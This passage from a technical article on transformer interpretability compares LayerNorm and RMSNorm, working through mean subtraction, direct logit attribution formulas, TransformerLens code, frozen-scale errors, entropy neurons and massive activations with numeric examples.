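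Subtracting the mean also affects the next weight matrix, even when the mean is small. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (Chun, 2026) uses the local learning coefficient, a Bayesian measure of how many parameters a model effectively has. For a single linear layer with k outputs and d inputs of full rank, the coefficient is kd/2. RMSNorm leaves it unchanged, but LayerNorm lowers it to k(d − 1)/2 because adding any multiple of **1** to any of the k rows of the weight matrix doesn't change the output.

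At a width of 4,096, this drop amounts to one parameter in 4,096. Chun proves the result only for single linear layers with squared loss, and its extension to deep networks is a conjecture. The drop doesn't depend on how large the mean was before LayerNorm removed it, so LayerNorm and RMSNorm can differ in this respect even if the residual stream appears to make the same angle with the mean direction before each.

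### Evidence that centring steadies training

Guo and colleagues argue that centring has practical benefits. They trained networks of linear layers and ReLUs, with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, to classify small images. The networks with 65 or 100 linear layers had residual connections, while those with 6, 15 or 35 did not. The mean and length of the last layer's input varied much more during training with RMSNorm than with LayerNorm. In the networks with residual connections, LayerNorm also kept the inputs shorter at every layer. All the networks still reached 100 percent training accuracy.

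The position of the ReLU probably explains much of this. In these networks, the norm's output goes straight into a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, so changing the mean changes how many coordinates stay nonzero. The two example vectors with opposite means show this effect.

| Vector | After LayerNorm and ReLU | Length | After RMSNorm and ReLU | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, −1, 1) | (1.41, 0, 0, 0) | 1.41 | (1.73, 0.58, 0, 0.58) | 1.91 |
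| (1, −1, −3, −1) | (1.41, 0, 0, 0) | 1.41 | (0.58, 0, 0, 0) | 0.58 |

With RMSNorm, the next layer's input is more than three times longer for one vector than for the other. In a transformer, a weight matrix sits between the norm and the nonlinearity, so a larger mean does not push every neuron's input in the same direction. The results give reason for caution about image classifiers of this kind, but they don't measure a language model's residual stream.

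Guo and colleagues also compared the norms in transformers. On Multi30K, a small set of English–German image captions, the RMSNorm model fell behind the LayerNorm model after the first 100 epochs. On AG News, a news classification task, the RMSNorm model was less accurate and less stable in training, averaged over five random seeds.

The gap nearly disappears in the other two comparisons. The third method in the table below is RMSNorm with centred weights, which is equivalent to LayerNorm apart from the effect of dropout.

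| Test | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | RMSNorm with centred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny on 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy | 57.3% | 57.1% | 57.8% |
| Fine-tuning GPT-3 Medium, test loss | 0.255 | 0.253 | 0.243 |

In both tests, LayerNorm differs more from its near-equivalent than from plain RMSNorm. Differences this small could easily be noise. Together, the four comparisons suggest that centring can help small transformers on small datasets, which is compatible with RMSNorm working well in large language models.

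### A perturbation study with opposite results

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, found an apparently large difference between LayerNorm and RMSNorm. They either changed the length of each residual-stream vector or rotated it towards a random perpendicular direction without changing its length. Both changes moved the vector the same distance δ, and they applied them at every token position in layers 8 to 15 of the Pythia models. They measured the increase in loss on 281 sentences from Wikipedia.

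Rotation did far more damage than changing the length in the LayerNorm models, but in TinyLlama, the only RMSNorm model tested, changing the length did about five times more damage than rotation.

| Model | Norm | Damage from rotation ÷ damage from length change, at δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | LayerNorm | 23.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm | 56.8 |
| OPT-1.3B | LayerNorm | 32.7 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | RMSNorm | 0.2 |

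Vardhan and Teja suggest that the type of norm is the likely cause, but their experiment can't separate its effect from those of other differences between TinyLlama and the Pythia models, such as Llama's gated MLP and the training data. The experiment also can't isolate the mean direction, because rotating the vector towards a random direction moves it mostly in directions other than **1**.

Nothing in the formulas suggests a reversal of this size. With either LayerNorm or RMSNorm, lengthening the stream affects a pre-norm model only by making later writes relatively smaller. Mean subtraction removes one direction, which usually holds a tiny share of the stream, so it would be surprising if omitting that step changed the ratio about a hundredfold.

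Vector length is another possible explanation, because the same δ disturbs a shorter vector more. The vectors in Pythia-410M typically have lengths of 15 to 25, but Vardhan and Teja give no lengths for TinyLlama. If some of its vectors have lengths close to 2, shortening them by δ = 2 would almost erase them, and any shorter than 2 would reverse direction. Setting δ to a fraction of each vector's length would rule this out. Testing the mean direction would also require shifts along **1** itself, ideally in pairs of models that differ only in their norm, like those Gupta and colleagues trained.

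### Measuring the mean in newer models

Gupta and colleagues measured no model larger than 8 billion parameters, and the only pre-trained RMSNorm models in their sample are from the Llama family. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) covers seven models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with widths from 2,304 to 8,192. However, it measures the lengths of vectors instead of their angles to **1**, and a vector's mean can't be determined from its length. The relative spread of the lengths falls roughly as 1/√d, as it would for random vectors.

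The same study notes that the stream's length is spread unevenly over the coordinates. This alone doesn't make m / r large. If a vector has a single nonzero coordinate, its cosine with **1** has magnitude 1/√d, the same as the random baseline. With k equal nonzero coordinates of the same sign, the magnitude is √(k/d). At a width of 4,096, reaching 0.1 would take about 41 such coordinates.

To measure how much of a particular model's residual stream lies along the mean direction, we need only m and r at the input to each norm and can discard the vectors. Useful summaries for each layer are the average of c, the average of c² and the largest absolute value of c. The largest value can reveal a few tokens with very large activations, which would hardly change an average over a million tokens. For comparison, the largest cosine among a million random vectors of width 4,096 would be around 0.08.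 Multiplying c by the sum of a neuron's gain-folded row gives the amount that centring would remove from the neuron's input at each token, which we can compare with its total input.

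## Direct logit attribution without mean subtraction

The final residual vector is the sum of the components' outputs, so we can split a logit into one part for each component. This is direct logit attribution, and it treats each output as if it went through the final norm and the unembedding alone. The final norm subtracts each output's own mean in a LayerNorm model but not in an RMSNorm model, so subtracting the mean when analysing an RMSNorm model attributes effects to components that they don't have.

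### The two formulas

The residual vector before the final norm is the sum x = c_1 + … + c_K, where the components are the embedding, the output of each attention head and each MLP, and any output biases. For token t, let u_t be its row of the unembedding, and let w_t = u_t G be that row with the final norm's gain folded in.

Attribution divides every component by the same frozen scale, r or s, taken from the original forward pass. If each component were normalised separately, the results generally wouldn't sum to the normalised residual stream. For example, c_1 = (4, 0, 0, 0) and c_2 = (−1, 1, −1, 1) sum to x = (3, 1, −1, 1). Their root mean squares are 2 and 1, so RMSNorm would turn them into (2, 0, 0, 0) and (−1, 1, −1, 1), which sum to (1, 1, −1, 1), whereas RMSNorm turns x into (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58).

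With the scale frozen, RMSNorm is linear, and the logit splits into

z_t = w_t · x / r = w_t · c_1 / r + … + w_t · c_K / r.

Component i contributes w_t · c_i / r.

For LayerNorm, the logit is w_t · Px / s + u_t · b. Because P is linear, Px is the sum of the centred components Pc_i, and component i contributes

w_t · Pc_i / s = (w_t · c_i − μ(c_i)(**1** · w_t)) / s,

where μ(c_i) is the mean of the component's coordinates. The norm bias leaves the fixed term u_t · b, which belongs to no component.

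Analysts often attribute the difference between two logits, such as those of the right answer and a wrong one. The same formulas apply, with w_t replaced by w, the difference between the two tokens' rows.

In models that normalise a sublayer's output before adding it to the stream, such as Trinity Large, c_i is the vector after that output norm. Splitting an attention layer into heads then requires freezing the output norm's scale as well.

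### What centring does to the example

Suppose token A has the gain-folded row w_A = (1, 2, 0, 1) and token B has w_B = (1, 0, 1, 0). The direction for their logit difference is w = (0, 2, −1, 1). Its dot product with c_1 is 0 and with c_2 is 4. In an RMSNorm model, r is √3, so c_1 contributes nothing to the logit difference and c_2 contributes 4/√3 ≈ 2.309.

If we centre the components by mistake, c_1 becomes (3, −1, −1, −1), whose dot product with w is −2. c_2 already has a mean of zero, so its contribution stays the same.

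| Component | RMSNorm model, correct | RMSNorm model, centred by mistake | LayerNorm model, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| c_1 | 0 | −1.155 | −1.414 |
| c_2 | 2.309 | 2.309 | 2.828 |
| Total | 2.309 | 1.155 | 1.414 |

In the LayerNorm model, the negative contribution of c_1 is real. Writing 4 into the first coordinate raises the mean by 1, so LayerNorm subtracts 1 from all four coordinates. That subtraction lowers the dot product with w by 2, because w's coordinates sum to 2. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean, so c_1 affects the logit difference only through the scale.

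The mistake removes μ(c_i)(**1** · w) / r from each component's contribution. The total removed across components is m(**1** · w) / r, which is 2 / √3 ≈ 1.155 here. The error is zero if the two tokens' rows have equal sums.

Subtracting the mean is an easy mistake to carry over from GPT-2. When GPT-2's writing weights are centred, every component of its residual stream already has zero mean, so an extra subtraction in an analysis script has no effect and goes unnoticed. The same script gives wrong attributions on Llama.

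### Errors that cancel in the total

Gupta and colleagues measured angles for the whole residual vector. Even when that vector's mean is small, the components that add up to it can have large means of opposite sign, which can still affect the individual attributions. For example, the earlier embedding e = (4, 3, 2, 3) and MLP output f = (−1, −2, −3, −2) also add up to x, and their means are 3 and −2.

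| Component | Correct | Centred by mistake | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 4.041 | 0.577 | −3.464 |
| f | −1.732 | 0.577 | 2.309 |
| Total | 2.309 | 1.155 | −1.155 |

The error in the total is the same as before, but the error in each part is at least twice as large. The MLP lowers the logit difference by 1.73, but the centred attribution gives an increase of 0.58. If the two means had been 3 and −3, the total would have been correct even though both parts were wrong.

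Checking that the contributions add up to the model's logit difference is still worthwhile, because it detects a missing component or an unfolded gain. It can't detect centring when m is near zero, so the mean of each component needs a separate check.

We can also write a component's error, before dividing by r, as

μ(c_i)(**1** · w) = ‖c_i‖ ‖w‖ cos α cos β,

where α is the angle between c_i and **1**, and β the angle between w and **1**. Both vectors have to lean towards the mean direction for the error to be large. At the random baseline for a width of 4,096, each cosine is about 1/64, and the error is about 1/64 of the contribution of a typical random component. For most components of a Llama-sized model, the mistake would therefore probably be harmless. It matters for components that write a large mean, and nothing in the measured angles of the whole stream rules those out.

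### The branch in TransformerLens

TransformerLens applies the right formula for each norm. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) contains the code for attribution, which stores a model's internal vectors during a forward pass and then processes them. The function `apply_ln_to_stack` takes a stack of components and, in simplified form, does this:

```
if norm_type in ("LN", "LNPre"):
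    stack = stack - mean over the width
return stack / stored_scale
```

"LN" is a full LayerNorm, and "LNPre" is the version left after folding. For the RMSNorm types, "RMS" and "RMSPre", the code skips the mean subtraction and only does the division.

A separate function handles single neurons without building a full vector for each one. A neuron with activation a and output weights v contributes

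(a / s)(v · w − μ(v)(**1** · w))

in a LayerNorm model. For RMSNorm, the code drops the second term and divides by r.

The file is a coverage report that records which lines the library's tests ran in June 2026. It marks the norm-type condition as always true, so no test in that run executed the RMSNorm path. That code is short and looks correct, but Llama users have reason to check a few attributions by hand.

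Neither branch multiplies by the gain. The function `logit_attrs` takes the dot product of the scaled components with the tokens' rows of the unembedding, so it gives w_t · c_i / r only after gain folding. On an unfolded model it uses u_t instead of w_t, and the result is wrong for both norms. `logit_attrs` also leaves out the unembedding bias, so for a folded GPT-2 the contributions add up to the logit minus that bias, which includes u_t · b.

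`stack_head_results` also omits the attention layers' output biases. The fuller decomposition adds a row labelled "bias" for them. Without that row, the components of a model with output biases don't sum to the residual stream.

The function `apply_ln_to_stack` can also recompute the final norm's scale for each vector in the stack. This option is for the logit lens, which reads the whole residual vector at an intermediate layer as though it were the last one, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. A running total therefore needs its own scale, but separate components should not be rescaled individually, as c_1 and c_2 showed. The recomputing option also runs the model's actual final norm, including any gain still in it, whereas the frozen-scale path only divides by the scale, so the two options differ by more than the scale on an unfolded model.

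### Two different all-ones vectors

Attribution work uses two kinds of mean subtraction, and each removes the component along an all-ones vector. The first vector is the mean direction **1** in the residual stream, with one entry for each of the d coordinates. The second has one entry for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary, and adding a multiple of it shifts every logit equally. RMSNorm doesn't affect the second kind of subtraction, because the softmax cancels this shift whichever norm the model uses.

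With a vocabulary of just A and B, the example gives the following logits.

| Treatment in an RMSNorm model | Logit of A | Logit of B | Difference | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.464 | 1.155 | 2.309 | 0.91 |
| Subtract the mean over the vocabulary | 1.155 | −1.155 | 2.309 | 0.91 |
| Subtract the mean over the coordinates of x | 1.155 | 0 | 1.155 | 0.76 |

The last row keeps r at √3. Recomputing the scale after centring would give a difference of 1.414, as in the LayerNorm model.

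A shift along the vocabulary's all-ones vector generally does not correspond to a shift along the residual stream's all-ones vector. The component c_1 adds 2.309 to both logits, so its whole effect lies along the vocabulary's all-ones vector, yet c_1 is at 60 degrees to the mean direction in the residual stream. Vocabulary centring reduces its contribution to each logit to zero, which is correct because c_1 does not affect the choice between A and B. Conversely, adding **1** to the stream with the scale frozen would raise A's logit by 4/√3 and B's by 2/√3, because their rows have different sums.

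With vocabulary centring, component i contributes (w_t − w̄) · c_i / r to token t's logit, where w̄ is the average gain-folded row over all tokens. Logit differences don't need this centring because w̄ cancels.

Logit soft-capping breaks the argument, as it does for the weights. Suppose the model replaces each logit z with 3 tanh(z / 3) before the softmax. The original logits become 2.458 and 1.101, a difference of 1.357. The vocabulary-centred logits become 1.101 and −1.101, a difference of 2.202. A component that shifts all the logits equally can now change the probabilities, and here c_1 makes the model less confident by pushing A's logit closer to the cap. We can still attribute the logits before the cap exactly as above, but the contributions add up to the uncapped difference, which is no longer the log of the probability ratio between the two tokens.

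### How much the frozen scale leaves out

Even the correct formula does not account for the fact that removing a component changes the length of the residual vector, and therefore the scale by which the final norm divides the remaining components. This happens under both LayerNorm and RMSNorm.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured the gap in GPT-2. They define a component's direct effect by subtracting its output from the final residual vector, running the norm again and taking the change in the logit. In an RMSNorm model, let A be the frozen-scale contribution of component c, D its direct effect, z the logit or logit difference, and r′ the root mean square of x − c. Then

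D = w · x / r − w · (x − c) / r′

D − A = w · (x − c)(1/r − 1/r′) = (z − A)(1 − r / r′).

The gap is the contribution of the other components multiplied by a relative change in scale. For LayerNorm, we replace r with s and leave the constant bias term out of z.

Removing c_1 from the example leaves c_2, whose root mean square is 1. The logit difference rises from 2.309 to 4, so the direct effect of c_1 is −1.691, although its attribution is zero. The mistaken value of −1.155 does not estimate this effect, because it depends on the component's mean and would be zero for any component whose coordinates sum to zero. Removing c_2 leaves c_1, which gives a logit difference of zero, so the direct effect of c_2 is 2.309, equal to its attribution.

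Baroni and colleagues summarise such gaps by the normalised mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap divided by the average size of the direct effect. For the two components here, this error is 1.691 / (1.691 + 2.309), or 42 percent. They computed it for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The sequences came from the Pile, excluding any with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

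| Version of GPT-2 Small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92–66.10% |
| Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | 57.85% | 38.52–74.52% |
| Fine-tuned until it has no LayerNorm | 0.00% | 0.00–0.00% |

To remove LayerNorm, Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a fixed average in one norm at a time, and fine-tuned the model on OpenWebText between replacements. GPT-2 Small took 300 fine-tuning steps. Its loss on the filtered Pile rose from 2.790 to 2.876, while a control fine-tuned for the same number of steps with its norms in place reached 2.811.

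Baroni and colleagues replaced the varying division with a constant scale but kept mean subtraction. The error fell to zero, so mean subtraction doesn't contribute to it. The algebra guarantees this zero, since a constant scale makes r / r′ equal to 1. In the control, fine-tuning alone didn't reduce the error, which is a more informative result.

An error of about half may overstate the error in a typical analysis, because the figure averages over all heads and tokens, while an analyst usually reports the few heads with the largest contributions on a particular prompt. Baroni and colleagues' formulas also use the raw logit, without subtracting the average over the vocabulary. The gap is proportional to z − A, so any offset shared by all the logits changes the gap, even though it has no effect on the predictions. The error could be quite different for logit differences.

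The error from freezing the scale also depends on how we define a direct effect. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) derives the direct effect of a layer with the scale held constant. Under that definition, frozen-scale attribution is exact except for the contribution of the output that replaces the removed one. Whether to hold the scale constant depends on whether we count it as a separate step between the component and the logit or as part of the final readout. Comparing a contribution with the result of deleting the component requires recomputing the scale.

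The recomputed scale usually works against the deletion. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied why deleting an attention head often hurts a model less than the head's attribution suggests. If the scale goes from S to S′, the change in the logit from a head in the last layer is

(S / S′ − 1) · logit + (S / S′) · (change in the head's contribution).

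The first term is usually positive when the logit is positive, because removing the head tends to shorten the residual vector, which makes S′ smaller than S. One head in Pythia-160M was tested on the 2 percent of tokens where its contribution was largest. The ratio S / S′ was above 1 for 91 percent of those tokens when the head's output was replaced with its output on unrelated text, for 99 percent when it was replaced with its average output, and for all of them when it was replaced with zeros.

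Even a ratio of 1.02 can matter, because it multiplies the whole logit. If the logit is 15 above the vocabulary average, the first term is 0.3, which would offset most of the loss from a head that contributed 0.5.

Across the GPT-2 and Pythia models, Rushing and Nanda estimate that the scale makes up for around 30 percent of a head's contribution, after capping the fraction between 0 and 100 percent for each token. Elsewhere, the paper gives 30 percent as the scale's share of the total compensation, which is a different quantity. They describe the number as directional, and it should be treated as no more than that.

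They also note that the mechanism works the same way in RMSNorm models, which agrees with the formula for D − A. But the effect sizes come from LayerNorm models, so the 49 percent shouldn't be read as an estimate for Llama or Gemma. Measuring the effects in those models takes little compute. One forward pass gives every component's output, and each direct effect then takes only a subtraction, a new root mean square and a dot product with w.

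Linear approximations can still be inexact when the scale is constant. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how a prediction would change if an internal vector came from a different prompt. On 480 prompts about who gave something to whom, it was no more accurate in the model without LayerNorm than in the fine-tuned control. They attribute the remaining errors to the network's other nonlinear parts.

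### Attribution studies on RMSNorm models

Analysts have used the RMSNorm formula since 2023. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model. McGrath and colleagues applied it to a 7-billion-parameter model of the same design, and *Logit Prisms* (Nguyễn, 2024) applied it to Google's gemma-2b. All three include the gain, freeze the scale and leave the components uncentred, but they differ in what they subtract from the logits.

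| Study | Token of interest | Mean subtracted from the logits |
|---|---|---|
| Lieberum and colleagues | The correct answer letter | Over A, B, C and D |
| McGrath and colleagues | The model's most likely next token | Over the whole vocabulary |
| Nguyễn | Several candidates side by side | None |

Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions by letter. The 70B model gets 68 percent right on this format, while the 1B and 7B models in the same family score about as well as guessing. The researchers computed every component's contribution to the correct letter's logit at the last token, using 128 questions from six subjects in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark.

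Subtracting the mean over the four letters gives three quarters of the gap between the correct letter and the average wrong one. This suits their question, because a component that raises the logits of all four letters together helps the model answer with a letter but not choose the right one. Subtracting the mean over the full vocabulary would have credited such components, as well as those that only push down tokens other than letters.

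Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers with 64 heads each, which gives 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs to rank. Of these, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80 percent of the summed positive contributions. To test the selection, Lieberum and colleagues ran the model on one question and replaced the outputs of these 45 components with their outputs on a second question. The model then mostly gave the answer to the second question. Several of the heads attend from the last token to the correct letter and copy it to the output.

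That test supports the set as a whole, but when components were replaced one at a time, the changes in the logit matched their attributions only loosely. The two components with the largest contributions had much smaller effects than expected. Lieberum and colleagues are not sure why, but say possible causes include the frozen scale and later layers that compensate. Another head had a far larger effect than its contribution because it mainly supplies information to the letter-copying heads, and attribution counts only what a component writes directly to the output.

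Lieberum and colleagues defend freezing the scale by pointing out that the last layers dominate the final root mean square, so replacing any one component barely changes it. They warn that setting late components to zero may be an exception. But the formula for D − A suggests that even a small change in scale can matter. If the other components contribute 10 to the net logit, a 1 percent change produces a gap of about 0.1, which is small beside the leading heads' contributions but could exceed those of many smaller components.

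McGrath and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the effect of replacing a layer's output in an RMSNorm model. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a named athlete plays. For each attention layer and each MLP, they computed its contribution to the logit, then replaced its output with its output on other prompts. The two measures of importance agreed poorly except in the late layers. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs that normally lower the leading token's logit did so less. In the middle layers, where this was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

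This means that a correct attribution describes the model as it ran but poorly predicts what the model would do without the component. Most of the response comes from later layers computing something different, so the response doesn't measure the frozen-scale error.

Nguyễn extends the formula backwards through the network by freezing more than the final scale. An attention head's output is a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so if we hold the attention weights constant, token p contributes

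α_p (w_t · M h_p) / (r r_p)

to the logit of t through that head. Here α_p is the attention weight, h_p the residual vector at token p before the layer, r_p its root mean square, and M the head's value and output matrices multiplied together, with the gain folded in. A LayerNorm model would need centring in two places, on h_p and on the head's output. For gemma-2b both would be mistakes, and their effects could compound.

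On the prompt "The capital city of France is", the contribution of attention layer 15 separates Paris from eight other capitals. Most of this contribution comes through one head that attends to the France token, and the largest part of that head's contribution comes from the token's embedding. With everything else frozen, the path from embedding to logit is a single matrix. Nguyễn applied the same matrix to the embeddings of other countries and found that it favoured their capitals too, which is better evidence than the original prompt alone.

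In a second example, the prompt is 7 + 2. The MLP in layer 16 makes an unusually large contribution towards 9, but none of its most active neurons mainly predicts 9. One separates odd from even digits, another suppresses 7, and their contributions add up to a peak at 9. This kind of result depends on the contributions being strictly additive, which the frozen scale ensures.

Nguyễn's plots also show why the vocabulary mean matters. In the capital-city example, the embedding makes a large positive contribution to the capitals' logits, and the first attention layer an equally large negative one. Nguyễn suggests that the input token predicts itself, because gemma-2b uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, and the network then has to cancel this. But the input at the last position is the word "is", and the plotted logits belong to capital cities. The plots would look the same if the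 embedding raised every token's logit equally and the attention layer then lowered them all equally. Subtracting w̄ from each token's unembedding row would separate the two explanations, and it is as valid for gemma-2b as for GPT-2.

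## Constant vectors in the residual stream

Researchers call vectors in the residual stream constant for different reasons. A multiple of **1** has the same value in every coordinate. The mean activation, which is the residual vector averaged over many tokens, varies across coordinates but is the same for every token. A learned bias that a layer adds to the stream is also the same for every token. A few tokens, usually including the first, have very large values in one or two coordinates, and these values hardly change from one text to the next. LayerNorm removes the multiple of **1** and keeps nearly everything else.

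| Vector | What stays the same | After LayerNorm | After RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| k**1** | The value in each coordinate | Gone, with no effect on the scale | k / r in every coordinate, and a larger scale |
| Mean activation or output bias | The vector at each token | Loses its coordinate mean, and the rest is divided by s | Kept in full, divided by r |
| Huge values in one or two coordinates | The value at certain tokens, in any text | Kept almost in full, and sets the scale | Kept in full, and sets the scale |

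### Vectors that are the same at every token

Suppose a layer has output bias c_0 = (2, 0, 0, 2) and the rest of a token's residual vector is v = (1, 1, −1, −1). Their sum is x = (3, 1, −1, 1). If the rest of the stream averages to zero over many tokens, c_0 is also the mean activation.

The coordinates of c_0 have a mean of 1, so LayerNorm subtracts 1 from each, leaving (1, −1, −1, 1), before dividing by the scale. Centring GPT-2's writing weights makes the same change to the stored vector. A centred GPT-2 can therefore have a large mean activation over tokens, even though the coordinates of every residual vector average to zero.

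Normalisation divides each token's vector by its own scale, so a component that is constant across tokens in the residual stream varies between them after the norm. In an RMSNorm model, c_0 becomes (1.15, 0, 0, 1.15) for x. If the rest of the vector were 2v, the stream would be (4, 2, −2, 0), with a root mean square of √6, and c_0 would become (0.82, 0, 0, 0.82). LayerNorm adds its bias after the division, so the bias is the same for every token.

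This variation preserves information that normalisation would otherwise remove. Without c_0, v and 2v both normalise to (1, 1, −1, −1), so no later layer could distinguish them. With c_0 added, RMSNorm gives (1.73, 0.58, −0.58, 0.58) for v and (1.63, 0.82, −0.82, 0) for 2v. A constant multiple of **1** would also work in an RMSNorm model, but in a LayerNorm model the constant vector must have a component perpendicular to **1**.

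### Controlling the scale through the mean direction

Let x now be any residual vector with zero mean and standard deviation s, and suppose a component adds k**1** to it. LayerNorm's output stays the same. In an RMSNorm model, the root mean square rises from s to √(s² + k²). Before the learned gain is applied, x's contribution to the output shrinks by the factor s / √(s² + k²), and every coordinate increases by k / √(s² + k²). With s = k = 1, both numbers are about 0.707. x's contribution is halved when k = √3 s, or about 1.73 standard deviations.

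If the stream already has a mean m, the new root mean square is √(s² + (m + k)²), so a component can also enlarge the rest of the normalised stream by cancelling the mean. For example, subtracting **1** from (3, 1, −1, 1) lowers the root mean square from √3 to √2, which makes the remaining part 1.22 times as large after normalisation.

A component in an RMSNorm model can change the model's confidence by adding a multiple of the all-ones vector **1** to the residual stream. Suppose the gain-folded unembedding rows for "yes" and "no" are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). For x = (3, 1, −1, 1), the logit difference is 4/√3 = 2.309, which gives "yes" a probability of 0.91 if these are the only two tokens. Adding **1** to x lowers the difference to 4/√6 = 1.633 and the probability to 0.84. In a LayerNorm model, the difference is 2.828 before and after the addition.

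The example works because both rows sum to 1, so the added term raises both logits equally and the softmax cancels it. When the rows have different sums, the component also changes the difference between the logits. For the rows (1, 2, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0) from the attribution example, adding **1** raises the logit difference from 2.309 to 2.449, because the added term outweighs the shrinkage.

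Given the angles that Gupta and colleagues measured, trained Llama models probably don't use the mean to shrink the rest of the vector on most tokens. Even when a token's vector is at 88.5 degrees to **1**, the mean shrinks the rest of it by only 0.03 percent. Models can also use other directions for the same purpose.

### Entropy neurons

The entropy neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2 control the LayerNorm scale by writing in directions that the unembedding maps to nearly zero. They do not use the mean direction.

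*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* finds these directions using the singular value decomposition of the unembedding, which gives perpendicular directions ordered by how strongly they affect the logits. GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions, and the effect drops to nearly zero around the 755th. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into the few directions after that. This is surprising because the model could have used that part of its width to distinguish tokens.

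The main experiment sets a neuron's activation to its average and measures the change in loss twice. The total effect recomputes the final norm's scale, and the direct effect holds it fixed. The share of the effect that goes through the scale is then

1 − direct effect / total effect.

For 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, the direct and total effects were about the same. For the six selected entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, so an analysis with a frozen scale would miss most of their effect.

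| Model | Norm | Approximate share of entropy neurons' effect through the scale |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | LayerNorm | 80% |
| Phi-2 | LayerNorm | 80% |
| Llama-2-7B | RMSNorm | 80% |
| Pythia 410M and 1B | LayerNorm | 30–40% |
| Gemma 2B | RMSNorm | 30–40% |

Both groups include models with LayerNorm and models with RMSNorm, so mean subtraction doesn't explain the difference. Dropout may matter. In two Pythia-160M models that differed only in whether training used dropout, the model trained with dropout had a weaker response in its last ten or so directions. That gives entropy neurons more room, but the comparison doesn't show that the neurons use that room.

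According to a footnote in the study, Llama's use of RMSNorm doesn't affect the procedure. That is right for comparing the two effects, as long as the frozen-scale formula leaves out the mean subtraction. The search for directions that the unembedding maps to almost zero needs more care. Writing along **1** would change the scale in Llama-2 but not in a fully centred GPT-2, where **1** is one of those directions because every unembedding row sums to zero. The study compared neurons with the 40 weakest directions of Llama-2's unembedding but didn't report how much of each neuron's output lies along **1**. A dot product between the neuron's output weights and **1** would measure this.

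The effect of these neurons is clearest on repeated text. In one experiment, GPT-2 Small was given 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again, which makes the second half easy to predict. Capping one entropy neuron's activation at its first-half average reduced the entropy of the second-half predictions by up to 70 percent. (Entropy is high when a model spreads probability over many tokens.) The neuron had been lowering the model's confidence, which slightly increases the loss when the prediction is right and reduces it when the model is confidently wrong.

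With a constant scale, a neuron that writes where the unembedding barely reads can hardly change the logits. Baroni and colleagues confirmed this with their LayerNorm-free version of GPT-2 Medium. They identified the same three entropy neurons in the original model, the fine-tuned control and the model without LayerNorm. Setting these neurons to their average values changed the loss in the original model, changed it much less in the control, and had no visible effect in the model without LayerNorm. Fine-tuning therefore accounts for part of the reduction in the neurons' effect.

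The model without LayerNorm was overconfident. Its predictions had an average entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and its calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.034. The original's error was probably 0.019, since the paper prints 0.0019 but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the disabled neurons are only part of the cause, and that the more varied size of the inputs to the attention layers and MLPs also contributes.

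### Massive activations

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a single coordinate's value whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer's output. Llama-2-7B has them in coordinates 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. Llama-2-13B has them in coordinates 2100 and 4743, only at the first token. Over 100 texts, these activations varied by about 6 percent of their size in Llama-2-7B and 1 percent in Llama-2-13B.

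Mean subtraction can't remove vectors with only a few nonzero coordinates. The cosine between **1** and a vector with j nonzero coordinates is at most √(j/d) in absolute value, which is 0.022 for two coordinates at a width of 4,096. Mean subtraction therefore removes less than 0.05 percent of such a vector's squared length. The table applies this to the average values that Sun, Chen and colleagues report, ignoring the other coordinates.

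| Model | Width | Massive activations | Cosine with **1** | Largest possible size | Mean of the coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4,096 | 2,557 and −1,507 | 0.006 | 0.022 | 0.26 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5,120 | −1,278 and −788 | −0.019 | 0.020 | −0.40 |

The two values in Llama-2-13B have the same sign, which puts the cosine near its limit. In Llama-2-7B they partly cancel.

Subtracting 0.26 hardly changes a value of 2,557, but it greatly changes the other coordinates, whose median magnitude is about 0.2. Even so, it has little effect on what the next layer receives, because RMSNorm divides by the vector's root mean square, which is about 46. The two massive activations become 55 and −33, and a typical other coordinate becomes about 0.004. Sun, Chen and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B, which uses RMSNorm, with Phi-2, which uses LayerNorm. In both models, a few massive activations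 almost entirely determined the scale, and the norm's outputs for different tokens were nearly identical.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain where the massive activations come from. One or two early sublayers write them, and in Llama-2-7B it is the MLP of the second layer. For the affected tokens, the gated MLP comes close to multiplying two linear functions of its input, so its output in an affected coordinate is roughly

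λ (u · n)²,

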